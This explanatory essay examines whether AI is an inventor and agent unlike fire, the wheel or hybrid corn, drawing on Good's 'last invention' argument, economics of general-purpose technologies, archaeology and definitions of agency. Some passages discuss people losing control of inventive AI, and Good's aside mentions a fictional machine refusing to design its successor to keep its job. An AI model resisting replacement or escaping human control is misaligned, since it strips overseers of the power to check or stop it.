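# Tools and inventors: how AI that can invent differs from fire, the wheel and other general-purpose technologies

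## The claim that AI is an inventor and earlier technologies were tools

Writers disagree about how far earlier technologies that changed how people live are a guide to artificial intelligence (AI). Many economists group AI with the steam engine and the electric motor, as a technology that spreads through the whole economy and prompts people to invent other things. Some AI researchers, and at least one well-known historian, think AI is different because an AI system can make the next invention itself. If they are right, new technology could stop depending on human inventors, and people could lose their say over what is invented.

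Roman Yampolskiy, a computer science professor who works on AI safety, made this claim in an interview on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO, *These Are The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030* (September 4, 2025). The podcast released a 37-minute excerpt, *AI Safety Expert Predicts The Next 20 Years!*, on May 22, 2026. Yampolskiy granted that fire and the wheel were huge changes, but said the "wheel itself is not an inventor", because somebody still had to think of the cart and the water mill. He argued that AI is a new inventor, and so is the last invention that people need to make. He also contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which can destroy a city but only if someone decides to use them. He expects a sufficiently advanced AI system to make its own decisions.

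The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari uses nearly the same examples in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his book *Nexus*. People who invent a printing press decide what to print, and people who invent an atom bomb decide which cities to bomb. He argues that AI starts to make such decisions itself and eventually decides "even which new AIs to develop". He concludes that AI is an agent and that every earlier technology was a tool. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post for a bookseller, he adds that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it or compose a new holy book, and he holds that AI can do both. He sees people losing control of the technology as the main risk.

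### Good's argument of 1965

The phrase "last invention" is much older than either man's use of it. It comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, packed the argument into a few sentences, which come apart into five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
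2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

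Good's third step requires the machine to design something better than itself, but his definition implies only that it designs machines better than people do. The natural way to fill this gap is to note that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a designer that far surpasses them should be able to improve on it.

Good also chose the word "need" with some care. He predicted that nothing would depend on people inventing any more, not that they would stop. He considered that a machine might refuse to cooperate, as in a science fiction story where one won't design its successor because it fears losing its job. He thought this a minor difficulty, since the machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

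Writers often leave out the proviso in the last step. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on the subject, that they almost always do. They also drop the opening sentence of Good's paper, in which he claims that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Vernor Vinge, who did much to popularize the idea of a technological "singularity", did quote the proviso in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good himself omits it in the conclusions of his paper, where he repeats that the machine will be the last invention people need make and says that it will more probably than not be built within the twentieth century.

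The machine is the last necessary invention only if the problem of control has a solution. If the machine is not docile, people need at least one more invention, a means of controlling it, and they have to come up with it unaided while dealing with something that out-thinks them. In Good's proviso, the solution comes from the machine, which Barrat takes to mean that Good did not expect people to know how to control it until it told them.

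Good had already worried about this in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), which imagined machines designing better machines and people handing over "all the problems of science and technology" to them. He wrote that whether this led to utopia or the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so it was important to give them the aim of serving human beings. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) described the procedure more concretely. Engineers would educate a machine as capable as a gifted person, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected science to then advance faster than ever before, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat". He guessed that this would happen in 1978, and he wanted a single such machine, sooner or later,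 under the control of the United Nations.

In 1965 Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much to the world as the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose value an earlier estimate had put at £100 billion or more. He added that it was uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative, because the human race might become redundant.

### General-purpose technologies

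The economists who see AI as one more entry in a familiar series have a precise idea of what the series is. A general-purpose technology, as Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, define it in a working paper that became a journal article in 1995, meets three criteria. (Economists often shorten the term to GPT, which is also the name of a family of AI models.)

- **Pervasiveness:** many different sectors of the economy use the technology as an input.
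- **Potential for improvement:** engineers can keep making the technology better and cheaper over a long period.
- **Innovational complementarities:** advances in the technology make research and development more productive in the sectors that use it.

Electric motors show how the criteria work together. They supplied less than 5% of the installed horsepower in the United States at the start of the twentieth century and more than 80% by 1930, while electricity became steadily cheaper and the motors more efficient. Steam engines drove machines through shafts and belts, which limited where factory owners could put the machines. Once each machine could have its own motor, owners could lay out their factories to suit the work. Cheaper power raised productivity, but Bresnahan and Trajtenberg trace much of the growth to that redesign.

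Economists call what the factory owners did "co-invention", meaning that adopters have to devise new processes and products before a general-purpose technology pays off. Their inventions in turn encourage further invention in the industry that makes the technology. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb review the literature on co-invention in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*. They treat AI as a technology of this sort, one that makes prediction cheaper as the internet made communication cheaper, but they note that whether it is a new general-purpose technology is still an open question.

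In the standard examples, people do all of the co-inventing. Electricity made new factory layouts possible, but an engineer or a manager had to think of them. Yampolskiy and Harari claim that AI could take over the co-inventing too. This is compatible with the economists' classification, since none of the three criteria depends on who does the inventing. AI might be pervasive, keep improving and make other people's research more productive, and also do research of its own.

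### The argument in four premises

In this section, a tool is something that extends what its user can do and takes its purpose from the user. An agent is a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal and would choose differently if the effects of those actions changed. An invention is a new, workable way of doing something, and its inventor is whoever or whatever forms the complete idea of it, rather than supplying equipment or following instructions.

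Yampolskiy, Harari and Good each give part of a longer argument. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. With every earlier technology, a person had to make the next invention.
2. An AI system can invent by itself.
3. The number of people then no longer limits invention, including the invention of better AI.
4. People then no longer control which inventions appear.

Premise 1 is a universal claim about history, so one counterexample would refute it. The counterexample would have to be a technology older than AI that formed the complete idea of an invention. An instrument that only helped a person have the idea would not count, however indispensable it was. The premise therefore depends on being able to distinguish inventing from helping to invent, even when the instrument contributed more than the person did.

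Premise 2, taken literally, is true if there is even one case in which the result was new and workable and the system, not its users, formed the complete idea. Both conditions can be hard to judge. In 1962 Good was already impressed by computer proofs that were better than the ones the programmers would have thought of. His example was a proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, which works by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image. Pappus of Alexandria had found the same proof about sixteen centuries earlier, and a proof is in any case a discovery about mathematics, not an invention in the sense defined above. It can also be hard to establish that a system invented something "by itself", because people may have chosen the problem, written the test that scores the answers, or picked one good answer out of a thousand bad ones. Each of these weakens the claim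 that the system did the work alone.

Premise 3 requires much more than a single case. AI systems would have to invent reliably and in many fields, including AI research, and running more copies of a system would have to substitute for hiring more researchers. The process also could not be held up by any other step that requires people. If every new drug still has to go through a trial that doctors run on human patients, the number of doctors and patients limits the invention of drugs, however many AI systems propose them. But the premise does not require anything as dramatic as Good's explosion. Invention could stop depending on the size of the human population and still speed up only modestly.

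Premise 4 is a claim about control of invention, so evidence about the amount of invention isn't enough to support it. Controlling research means having the power to choose what to investigate, to understand and check the results, and to stop the work. The director of a large laboratory may invent nothing for years and still keep all of these powers. Defenders of the premise have to show that people would lose at least one of them once AI systems did the inventing. Yampolskiy argues that nobody can test a truly novel result for safety in advance, which would undermine the power to check results.

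Good made people's control of the machine a condition of his 1965 argument and left open whether they would meet it, whereas loss of control is the conclusion of the four-premise argument. A reader who believes that the machine will be docile could accept the first three premises and reject the fourth.

### Two contrasts in one

When Yampolskiy says that the wheel is not an inventor, he is distinguishing things that can form new ideas from things that cannot. His remark that someone has to decide to use a nuclear weapon makes a different distinction, between things that choose their own actions and things that need a user. Harari joins the two in his guest post, where he writes that AI can "make decisions and create ideas by itself" and concludes that it is an agent. The ability to make decisions supports that conclusion, while the ability to create ideas is a reason to call AI an inventor.

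At least in principle, a technology can have either agency or the ability to invent without having the other. Good remarked that homing missiles behave as if they had motives. A homing missile changes course as its target moves, which makes it at least a candidate for agency, but it will never invent anything. An engineer might ask a program for a new antenna design and receive one that nobody had thought of. If the program then does nothing until the next request, it has some claim to being an inventor but hardly any to being an agent. The wheel and the printing press are neither, while Good's ultraintelligent machine would be both, at least where he imagines it improving itself.

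The first three premises are about who or what can invent, and how much. Evidence about agency matters most for the fourth, because a system that pursues its own goals might choose what to investigate or resist being stopped, while a program that waits for requests would not. If an AI system designed a new kind of weapon but had no means of building or firing it, the system would be an inventor, unlike the wheel, but a person would still have to decide to use the weapon.

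## What fire, the wheel and research tools did for later inventions

The first premise is that, with every technology before AI, a person had to make the next invention. Earlier technologies did contribute to later inventions, though people who defend the premise with the example of the wheel can suggest otherwise. Fire let people make pottery and metals, and it may have helped their brains grow. The wheel became a component of many later machines, while microscopes and new ways of breeding plants changed how people invent. The premise can still hold as long as a person formed each new idea.

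### Fire

Lightning starts fires naturally, so what early humans invented was ways of using fire and, probably much later, a way of making it. Possible traces of fire use at Koobi Fora and Chesowanja in Kenya date from about 1.5 million years ago, but *The discovery of fire by humans* notes that the baked clay at Chesowanja could have come from a natural fire nearby. Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel has remains of hearths from about 780,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found no fire-striking tools there, according to Science News' *Neandertals mastered fire-making tools 400,000 years ago*, so the people who used the hearths may have collected their fire from wildfires.

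The oldest good evidence that people made fire comes from Barnham in Suffolk, England. Nick Ashton of the British Museum and his colleagues reported it in *Nature* in December 2025. They found sediment heated by fire about 415,000 years ago, flint handaxes cracked by the heat, and two small pieces of pyrite (Nature Asia, *Early evidence for deliberate fire-making*, 2025). Pyrite gives off sparks when struck with flint. It doesn't occur naturally within nearly ten miles of the site, so somebody probably carried it there.

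Until then, the earliest known evidence of fire-making was about 50,000 years old and came from French handaxes whose wear *Neandertal fire-making technology inferred from microwear analysis* attributes to striking pyrite. *Use it or lose it* objects that nobody found any pyrite on those handaxes. At Barnham, by contrast, the team found pyrite but no scars from striking it, as Scientific American's *Ancient humans were making fire 350,000 years earlier than scientists realized* points out. Most outside specialists who commented still found the case convincing, including Dennis Sandgathe, an archaeologist who describes himself as generally sceptical of claims about early fire-making.

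The fire-makers were probably not members of our own species. Chris Stringer, a specialist in human evolution, thinks they were early Neanderthals, because a skull of about the same age from Swanscombe, another English site, is almost certainly from one. But he told Davis in *Earliest fire-making dating back 400,000 years unearthed in Suffolk, England* that Barnham has produced no human fossils. So the "person" in the first premise has to include other kinds of human.

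Sandgathe doubts that the skill was common. Archaeologists have explored dozens of sites from this part of the Stone Age and found pyrite at none of the others, and he thinks people discovered and forgot fire-making many times. Pyrite decays in humid air, so its absence is weaker evidence than it seems. But Marie Soressi, an archaeologist at Leiden University, also thinks it quite possible that people invented fire-making and then lost it because so few of them were alive at the time. If so, even an invention this useful needed a large enough population to survive.

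Once people could apply heat whenever they wanted, they could change a material's properties as well as its shape. Ashton's team suggests that fire-making may have helped people develop glue for fixing stone tools to handles. *Burn Selection* dates heat-treated stone tools to between 174,000 and 72,000 years ago. Pottery depends on a fire hot enough to harden clay permanently. Smelting copper requires a charcoal fire, which supplies both heat and the carbon monoxide that strips oxygen from the ore.

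Each of these inventions also required another idea. Pottery needs fire, for example, but the oldest known vessels are only about 20,000 years old, and people had used hearths for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone made a pot.

### The cooking hypothesis

Richard Wrangham, a biological anthropologist at Harvard, has argued that fire also changed the people who used it. Ben-Dor and Barkai (2025), in *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking*, summarize his hypothesis as the claim that cooking led to a smaller digestive system and a larger brain in *Homo erectus*, an early human species. Cooked food is easier to chew and digest, so an animal that cooks can manage with a smaller gut and has more energy for its brain, which uses a lot. If Wrangham is right, fire improved the inventors themselves, which tools don't normally do.

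The main objection is that *Homo erectus* appeared about 1.9 million years ago, well before the first solid evidence of controlled fire. In *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (2016), Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues graded the evidence from 14 finds and saw a clear link between fire and human tools or bones only from about 790,000 years ago. By then brains had already grown a great deal. *Homo ergaster*, which lived between about 1.9 and 1 million years ago, had a brain of 800 to 880 cubic centimetres, compared with 510 to 650 for the earlier *Homo habilis*. When Cornélio and colleagues plotted brain volume against time, the growth followed a straight line, with no sign of a change when evidence of fire appears.

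They also fed mice either raw or roasted beef for four days and found that the mice got no more energy from the roasted beef than from the raw. This is weak evidence about people who ate roots and seeds, since researchers agree that cooking makes more of the energy in plants available.

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that ash and charcoal rarely survive for a million years, so the first cooks may have left nothing to find. *Fermentation technology as a driver of human brain expansion* accepts that people probably controlled fire before the oldest surviving evidence of it, but argues that keeping a fire going takes planning, which is a lot to expect of an animal whose brain was barely larger than an ape's for its size. The paper proposes that fermented food started the growth in brain size instead. *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* also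 considers cooking at such an early date unlikely. Pounding and slicing food with stone tools would also have made it easier to eat.

Ben-Dor and Barkai accept that *Homo erectus* may have used fire but doubt that cooking was the reason. They estimate that gathering plants brought in about 1,443 calories an hour and that cooking would have added a few hundred, fewer than it took to maintain a fire. A hippopotamus, however, could feed 25 people for 22 days, so a fire that smoked the meat and kept lions away from it would have been much more useful. Every early fire site on their list with recorded animal remains includes large animals.

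Their figures are rough. The estimate for hunting large animals, 16,269 calories an hour, comes from eight records of people hunting with bows or spears, and *Homo erectus* had no bows. They calculate that cooking would have added about 1,200 calories to the meat from each hour of hunting. That is more than the "high hundreds" of calories an hour that they allow for the fire, so their case against cooking is stronger for plants than for meat.

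On the present evidence, it is hard to believe that cooking started the growth of the human brain, but it could have contributed later. The Barnham fires date from between 500,000 and 300,000 years ago. In *Evidence found that humans made fire 400,000 years ago* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025), the archaeologist Juan Manuel Jiménez Arenas says that human groups in this period had larger brains, worked stone in new ways and hunted more big game. Even the strong version of Wrangham's hypothesis would leave the first premise intact, because people with larger brains are still people. But it would mean that fire raised the ability to invent, at the very slow pace of natural selection.

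### The wheel

The wheel may owe its existence to fire, because it may have started as a way to move copper ore towards the smelter. Alacoque, Bulliet and James (2024), in *Reconstructing the invention of the wheel using computational structural analysis and design*, argue that miners in the Carpathian Mountains of eastern Europe developed it from as early as 3900 BC, in three steps:

1. **Rollers in sockets.** A load can travel on loose logs, but someone has to keep carrying the logs from the back to the front, which is awkward in a narrow mine tunnel. Miners cut sockets into the underside of the ore box so that the rollers moved along with it.
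2. **The wheelset.** The rollers had grooves where the box rested on them. Miners widened the grooves into one long, thin section, which left an axle with a disc at each end. The wheels and the axle turned as a single piece.
3. **Independent wheels.** Some 500 years later, people made wheels that turned separately from the axle. Carts became easier to steer, and the joint between wheel and axle was under less stress.

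The advantage of a thin axle is leverage. For a cart that rests on plain bearings, Alacoque and colleagues derive the pushing force *P* as

P = μmgk / √(1 + μ²(1 − k²))

where *m* is the mass of the cart without its wheels, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *μ* is the coefficient of friction between the axle and the cart, and *k* is the radius of the axle divided by the radius of the wheel. A plain roller has no separate axle, so *k* is 1 and the force is simply *μmg*, the same as for dragging the load over a surface with that friction. Suppose that the cart has a mass of 100 kg and that *μ* is 0.3. The plain roller then needs a push of about 294 newtons, while an axle one-tenth as wide as its wheels needs about 28.

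The force falls every time the axle gets a little thinner. Miners could therefore have arrived at the wheel through small improvements, each useful on its own, without anyone having to picture a wheel in advance.

The archaeological support for this story is indirect. Excavators in the Carpathian region have found more than 150 clay models of four-wheeled wagons, apparently drinking mugs, from a culture that dates to no later than 3600 BC. The models have fixed wheelsets, which turn corners badly but would work well in a straight tunnel, and show no sign of a yoke for animals. Alacoque and colleagues admit there is no direct evidence of rollers in the region. In *12,000-year-old spindle whorls and the innovation of wheeled rotational technologies*, Yashuv and Grosman (2024) point out that wheeled vehicles appeared at about the same time in parts of the Near East, the Balkans and the rest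 of Europe. Most researchers think these vehicles developed from sledges and the use of animals to pull loads.

Yashuv and Grosman trace the mechanical principle back much further. They studied 113 stones with holes or partial holes from a 12,000-year-old village near the Sea of Galilee and concluded that most were spindle whorls. A whorl is a small weight on a stick that keeps the stick spinning while somebody twists fibres into thread. Almost all the finished stones have the hole at or near the centre of mass, which is necessary for the stick to spin evenly. A craft expert spun flax with replicas. The researchers have not yet examined the stones for signs of wear, so the identification isn't certain.

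A whorl on its stick is a disc on an axle. If Yashuv and Grosman are right, people had the working principle of the wheel about 6,000 years before anyone used it to carry loads. The potter's wheel, which they describe as another case of adding rotation to an existing craft, is probably related to the cartwheel rather than descended from it. The water mill came later. In the one the Roman engineer Vitruvius described, a river turned a paddle wheel, and toothed wheels passed the motion on to a millstone.

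Having the wheel did not make further inventions inevitable. People in Mexico made wheeled figurines long before Europeans arrived, but archaeologists know of no full-sized carts there from the same period. The lack of draught animals may explain this. Anyone could have developed the wheel further, but the wheel could not produce a cart by itself.

### Inventions as combinations of earlier inventions

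The economist W. Brian Arthur generalized from this sort of history in *The Nature of Technology* (2009). Yashuv and Grosman cite him for the idea that a new technology is a "combination of other technologies". Arthur describes a technology as a means to a human purpose, made of parts that are themselves technologies with their own purposes. Vitruvius's mill, for example, combines a paddle wheel, an axle, gears and millstones, each with its own history. In Arthur's account, all technologies ultimately rely on natural effects that people have learned to use, such as friction or combustion.

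Every successful combination of components can become a part of something else, so the number of possible inventions grows faster than the number of existing ones. Ten components give 45 possible pairs and twenty give 190, not counting combinations of three or more. The wheel therefore contributed to later invention simply by being available as a part.

Almost all of the possible combinations are useless, though, so someone has to find the good ones. Arthur's description of technology as creating itself out of itself is consistent with the first premise, because he compares technology to a coral reef, which grows through the activity of small living creatures, and human inventors play that role in technology. He explains where the material for inventions comes from and assumes that people do the combining.

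### More people, more ideas

If people have to find the combinations, the number of people matters. *Spread of the cycles* describes a feedback loop between fire and population. Early humans may have carried natural fire to new places, which increased the food available to them. The extra food supported more people, who used more fire.

Michael Kremer, another economist, proposed a loop for technology in general in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In its simplest form, his model has three assumptions:

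- **Production:** output is *Y = Ap^α*, where *A* is the level of technology, *p* is the number of people and *α* is between 0 and 1. The amount of land is fixed, so output per person falls as the land fills up.
- **Population:** the population grows until output per person is down to the level needed for subsistence, *ȳ*.
- **Ideas:** everyone has the same small chance of thinking of something useful, and everybody can use an idea once one person has had it. Technology therefore grows at the rate *gp*, where *g* measures how productive each person is as an inventor.

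Output per person is *Ap^(α−1)*. Setting this equal to *ȳ* gives a population of *p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))*, so better technology supports more people. If *α* is one-half, for example, technology that is twice as good supports four times the population. The population therefore grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Since technology grows at the rate *gp*, the population grows at the rate *gp*/(1−α).

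The growth rate in this result depends on *p*, so a population twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. The percentage rate therefore keeps rising as the population grows, whereas in ordinary exponential growth, like that of money in a savings account, it stays constant.

Kremer compared the model with estimates of world population going back a million years, and for most of that time the growth rate rose with the number of people. He also used a natural experiment from the end of the last ice age, when melting ice sheets raised the sea and cut Eurasia and Africa off from the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The larger regions could hold more people, so they should have developed more technology, and by about 1500 the ranking by technology matched the ranking by size. Neither test is very strong, because estimates of prehistoric population are largely guesswork and a handful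 of regions can differ in many other ways, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate.

The loop also can't speed up indefinitely, because people take about twenty years to grow up. Kremer's formula, taken literally, has the population growing without bound within a finite time, which is impossible. World population growth peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s, then slowed as richer families had fewer children. Kremer extended his model to allow for this.

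Technology fed back into invention long before computers existed. Fire and farming helped produce more inventors, but each new inventor had to be born, fed and taught. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would require a feedback loop that doesn't depend on human reproduction.

### Methods of inventing

A technology can also make existing inventors more productive. The classic example is hybrid corn, which the economist Zvi Griliches studied in the 1950s. Plant breeders make corn plants fertilize themselves for several generations to get an inbred line, which is uniform but weak. A cross between two unrelated inbred lines can be much more vigorous than either parent, but the seed for this cross grows on one of the weak parents, so there is very little of it to sell.

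The double cross, which Griliches traces to the breeder D. F. Jones in 1918, solved this problem. A breeder crosses line A with line B and line C with line D, then crosses the two resulting hybrids. The seed for farmers therefore grows on a vigorous hybrid plant, which produces plenty of it.

The double cross is a procedure for breeding hybrid corn, not a particular variety. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, called it "an invention of a new method of innovating". Breeders had to repeat the whole process for each locality, because a hybrid that did well in Iowa might not suit the insects, diseases or growing season of Georgia. Hybrids generally yielded 15 to 20% more than the older varieties, but while parts of Iowa had planted 10% of their corn acreage with them by 1936, parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that share until after 1948, thirty years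 after Jones's idea.

Griliches explained most of the differences by money and geography. Seed companies started where they expected the largest profits, usually where farmers grew the most corn. Hybrids also spread more easily east or west than north or south, because latitude largely determines the length of the growing season. Public experiment stations in Minnesota and Wisconsin began work on hybrids early, which helped hybrids spread north faster than south. The method made each breeder more productive, but people still had to choose where to use it, and a region didn't benefit until somebody bred a hybrid for it.

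Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, use the corn example to separate two questions about a technology. How widely do people use it? And does it change the way they invent? Wide use is part of what makes a technology general-purpose. If the answer to the second question is yes, the technology is what Griliches in 1957 called "the invention of a method of inventing". The answers vary independently, as these examples show:

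| Technology | Where people use it | Does it change how people invent? |
|---|---|---|
| New materials for drug research | Particular laboratory processes | No, they make existing work cheaper or better |
| Genetically engineered research mouse | Biomedical research | Yes |
| Double-cross breeding | Corn and some other crops | Yes |
| Electric motor | Most of the economy | Not directly, though its users had to invent new ways of working |
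| Digital computing | Most of the economy | Yes |

The research mouse is the clearest example of a method of inventing with a narrow use. Geneticists engineered one type, the Oncomouse, to develop cancer, which gave medical researchers a new way to study the disease and test treatments. The mouse has no obvious use for people who design aircraft or power stations.

Lenses are harder to classify. Spectacles benefit their owners directly by helping them read. Lenses in microscopes and telescopes let people see things that nobody had seen before, and whole fields of research followed. Cockburn and colleagues think these indirect effects were enormous. They also credit the historian Joel Mokyr with observing that a method of inventing doesn't have to be a device. The university is an example of such a method, because it changed how people organize research.

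In "The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation", Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern expected deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, to be both a general-purpose technology and a method of inventing. Their example was Atomwise, a company that used neural networks to predict which molecules might work as drugs, although no drug found this way had reached the market when they wrote. They thought deep learning might "automate discovery" wherever classification or prediction was the bottleneck, and might also let researchers take on problems they could not tackle before.

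Cockburn and colleagues still treated AI as a research tool, like the microscope. The answer to both of their questions can be yes whether people have all of the ideas or the system has some of them itself, so their classification does not distinguish these cases.

### Did any earlier technology do the inventing?

In most of these cases, it is easy to say who had the idea. Someone saw something through a microscope and worked out what to do about it. Three cases fit the first premise less well.

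The wheel developed gradually, but Alacoque and colleagues think it still had inventors, though not a lone one with a sudden insight. In their view, a few distinct innovations interrupted centuries of slow change. Even if miners thinned their rollers a little at a time, and there was no moment when one of them thought of a wheel and axle, someone at each step had to notice that the altered roller worked better and make the next one the same way. The idea therefore came from people rather than from their tools, though it may have been spread over many of them.

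Breeders of hybrid corn chose which lines to cross, but the genes recombined in the corn, and breeders often needed field trials to find out which cross would do best. It would be odd to say that a breeder had the complete idea of the winning variety before the trial. The most natural description is that the breeder formed it afterwards, on seeing which cross had won and learning how to produce it again. This description is consistent with the premise, but it implies that a person can become the inventor of something by recognizing it.

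The hardest case is a design program that Alacoque and colleagues wrote to test their theory. Nothing in the program described a wheel and axle. It started with a solid wooden roller and altered it repeatedly to reduce the force needed to push a cart and to keep the structure stiff. Two grooves appeared in the roller and deepened, then the middle narrowed into an axle while the ends grew into wheels. The process took 776 rounds and 9 hours 38 minutes on a computing cluster.

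The researchers worked backwards from the wheel, looking for a goal, a starting shape and a set of physical conditions that would lead the program to it. They also restricted the search to shapes symmetrical around an axis. Because most of the idea was in place before the program ran, the result doesn't show that the program reinvented the wheel.

But engineers have used the same general technique, topology optimization, since the late 1980s to design parts whose final shape they did not know in advance. They specify the loads, the material and the space available, and the software computes where the material should go. Few people would call this AI. If the engineer who sets the problem is the inventor of the resulting part, the first premise is true of every technology discussed here. If the inventor is whatever produced the shape, the premise is true of fire, the wheel, the microscope and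 the double cross but false of topology optimization, so it stopped being true some decades before the AI systems that Yampolskiy and Harari have in mind.

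## What makes a system an agent

There is little reason to worry about losing control of a topology optimization program, whether or not it is the inventor of the parts it designs, because it computes a shape and stops. Yampolskiy and Harari think AI systems are becoming agents. "We're switching to agents," Yampolskiy said in an interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed. Whether he is right depends on what an agent is, and it matters most for the fourth premise, that people will lose control of invention.

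Computer scientists have never settled on one definition of an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare seven in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. The best known, from a 1995 textbook, includes anything that can be viewed as sensing its environment and acting on it. A thermostat meets that definition, so the definition can't explain why anyone would find agents alarming.

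### Three accounts of agency

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's account is nearly as permissive. We take what he calls the intentional stance towards a thing when we assume it has a goal, work out what it ought to do to achieve that goal, and predict that it will do so. People playing against a chess computer assume that it is trying to win and predict that it will take an undefended queen, without tracing its electronics. On Dennett's account, a thing is an agent if the intentional stance is the best way to predict its behaviour.

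However, a thing can accidentally behave as if it had a goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. Dennett can reply that physics predicts the rock just as well. But the easiest way to predict a thermostat is to suppose that it wants the room at 20 degrees, and Dennett accepted that thermostats qualify in a minimal sense.

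Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, are far stricter. They start from the everyday idea of a system that does something by itself according to a goal or norm, and derive three conditions:

- **Individuality:** the system marks itself off from its surroundings, as a cell does by constantly rebuilding its own membrane. It isn't enough for an observer to decide where the system begins and ends.
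- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the active source of what happens between it and its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** the system regulates its activity by norms of its own, which it can fail to meet.

A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their tremors, but the tremors serve no norm, so they aren't actions. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth serves the kitten's need for a stable temperature, but it is the cat that acts. A bacterium that swims towards food under the control of its own metabolism meets all three conditions, because it is an individual, it is the source of the movement, and the movement serves its own need for food.

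Asymmetry is harder to define than it looks. An agent doesn't always supply the energy for its actions, because a gliding bird uses the wind's. Nor does it always have the greater influence on events, because gravity dominates the fall of someone who dives off a cliff just as it does the fall of someone who slips. Barandiaran and his co-authors write *S* for the state of the agent and *E* for the state of the environment. Each affects the other:

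dS/dt = F_Q(S, E) and dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Here *Q* is the set of conditions that shape the interaction. So far the two sides are on an equal footing. The asymmetry is that the agent can sometimes change a subset *p* of those conditions:

Δp = H_T(S)

where *T* is the limited period in which it does so. The diver's leg muscles replace standing on rock with free fall, and gravity does the rest.

By this standard, robots are agents only in a loose sense, because a designer joined their parts and the designer's criteria determine whether they are doing well. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if a system needs an observer to give it an identity, that observer needs another observer, and so on without end unless something defines itself. That seems right, but it only shows that some individuals must define themselves. One living observer ends the regress, and the argument doesn't rule out that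 this observer could recognize agents of other kinds.

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the three conditions to large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and generate text by predicting what comes next. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model is not the product of its own activity, has no norms or goals of its own, and is only partly the source of its interactions. They call it "a library-that-talks". But they also criticize people who dismiss language models as mere statistics, because this overlooks what the models can do.

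### The "Discovering Agents" test

Kenton and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, take a position between these two. They define an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. The rock would not move if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

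Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability *q* = 0.9 and in the left-hand square the rest of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

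pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

If it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. The difference between the two is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is negative when exactly one of *p* and *q* is below one-half. So a mouse that wants the cheese should switch to the left if the cheese is usually there, or if the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. A clockwork mouse that always turns right would get the cheese just as often under the original conditions, but it would never switch.

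The same kind of experiment can distinguish the goal from the means. If the experimenters make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, changes in the ice should stop affecting its choice, because the mouse cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. The system must have some way of finding out about each change. The mouse can learn from repeated trials, and a person can be told.

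Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to a thermostat. Suppose somebody swaps the heater for a cooler. When the room is cold, the thermostat still turns the device on, and it leaves it on as the room gets colder. It fails the test because it responds to the temperature but doesn't adapt when its actions have a different effect. The thermostat and its design process, taken together, do pass, because the designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the swap. An ordinary homing missile fails for the same reason as the thermostat. If someone had reversed its fins, it would steer away from its target.

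Whether a chess program passes the test depends on how it chooses its moves. Many programs use the rules to work out where each move could lead. If someone tells such a program that pawns can now move backwards, the same search will find different moves. The program therefore passes, as long as editing the rules counts as informing it and not as building a new one. Another program might play whichever move a trained neural network rates highest, without looking ahead, and it would keep playing ordinary chess after the rules changed. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy fixed by training is generally not an agent, but that the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy for a different game.

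A language model that answers one question is harder to classify. If a user always does the opposite of what the model advises, the model gets no information about this after it answers, so it gives this user the same advice as everyone else. But if the user mentions the habit in the question, the model may well answer differently. The model has not adapted if its policy is the whole mapping from questions to answers, because that mapping stayed the same and only the question changed. It has adapted if reading about the user's habit counts as learning what its answer will do. The same difficulty arises with people, who also learn about consequences by being told.

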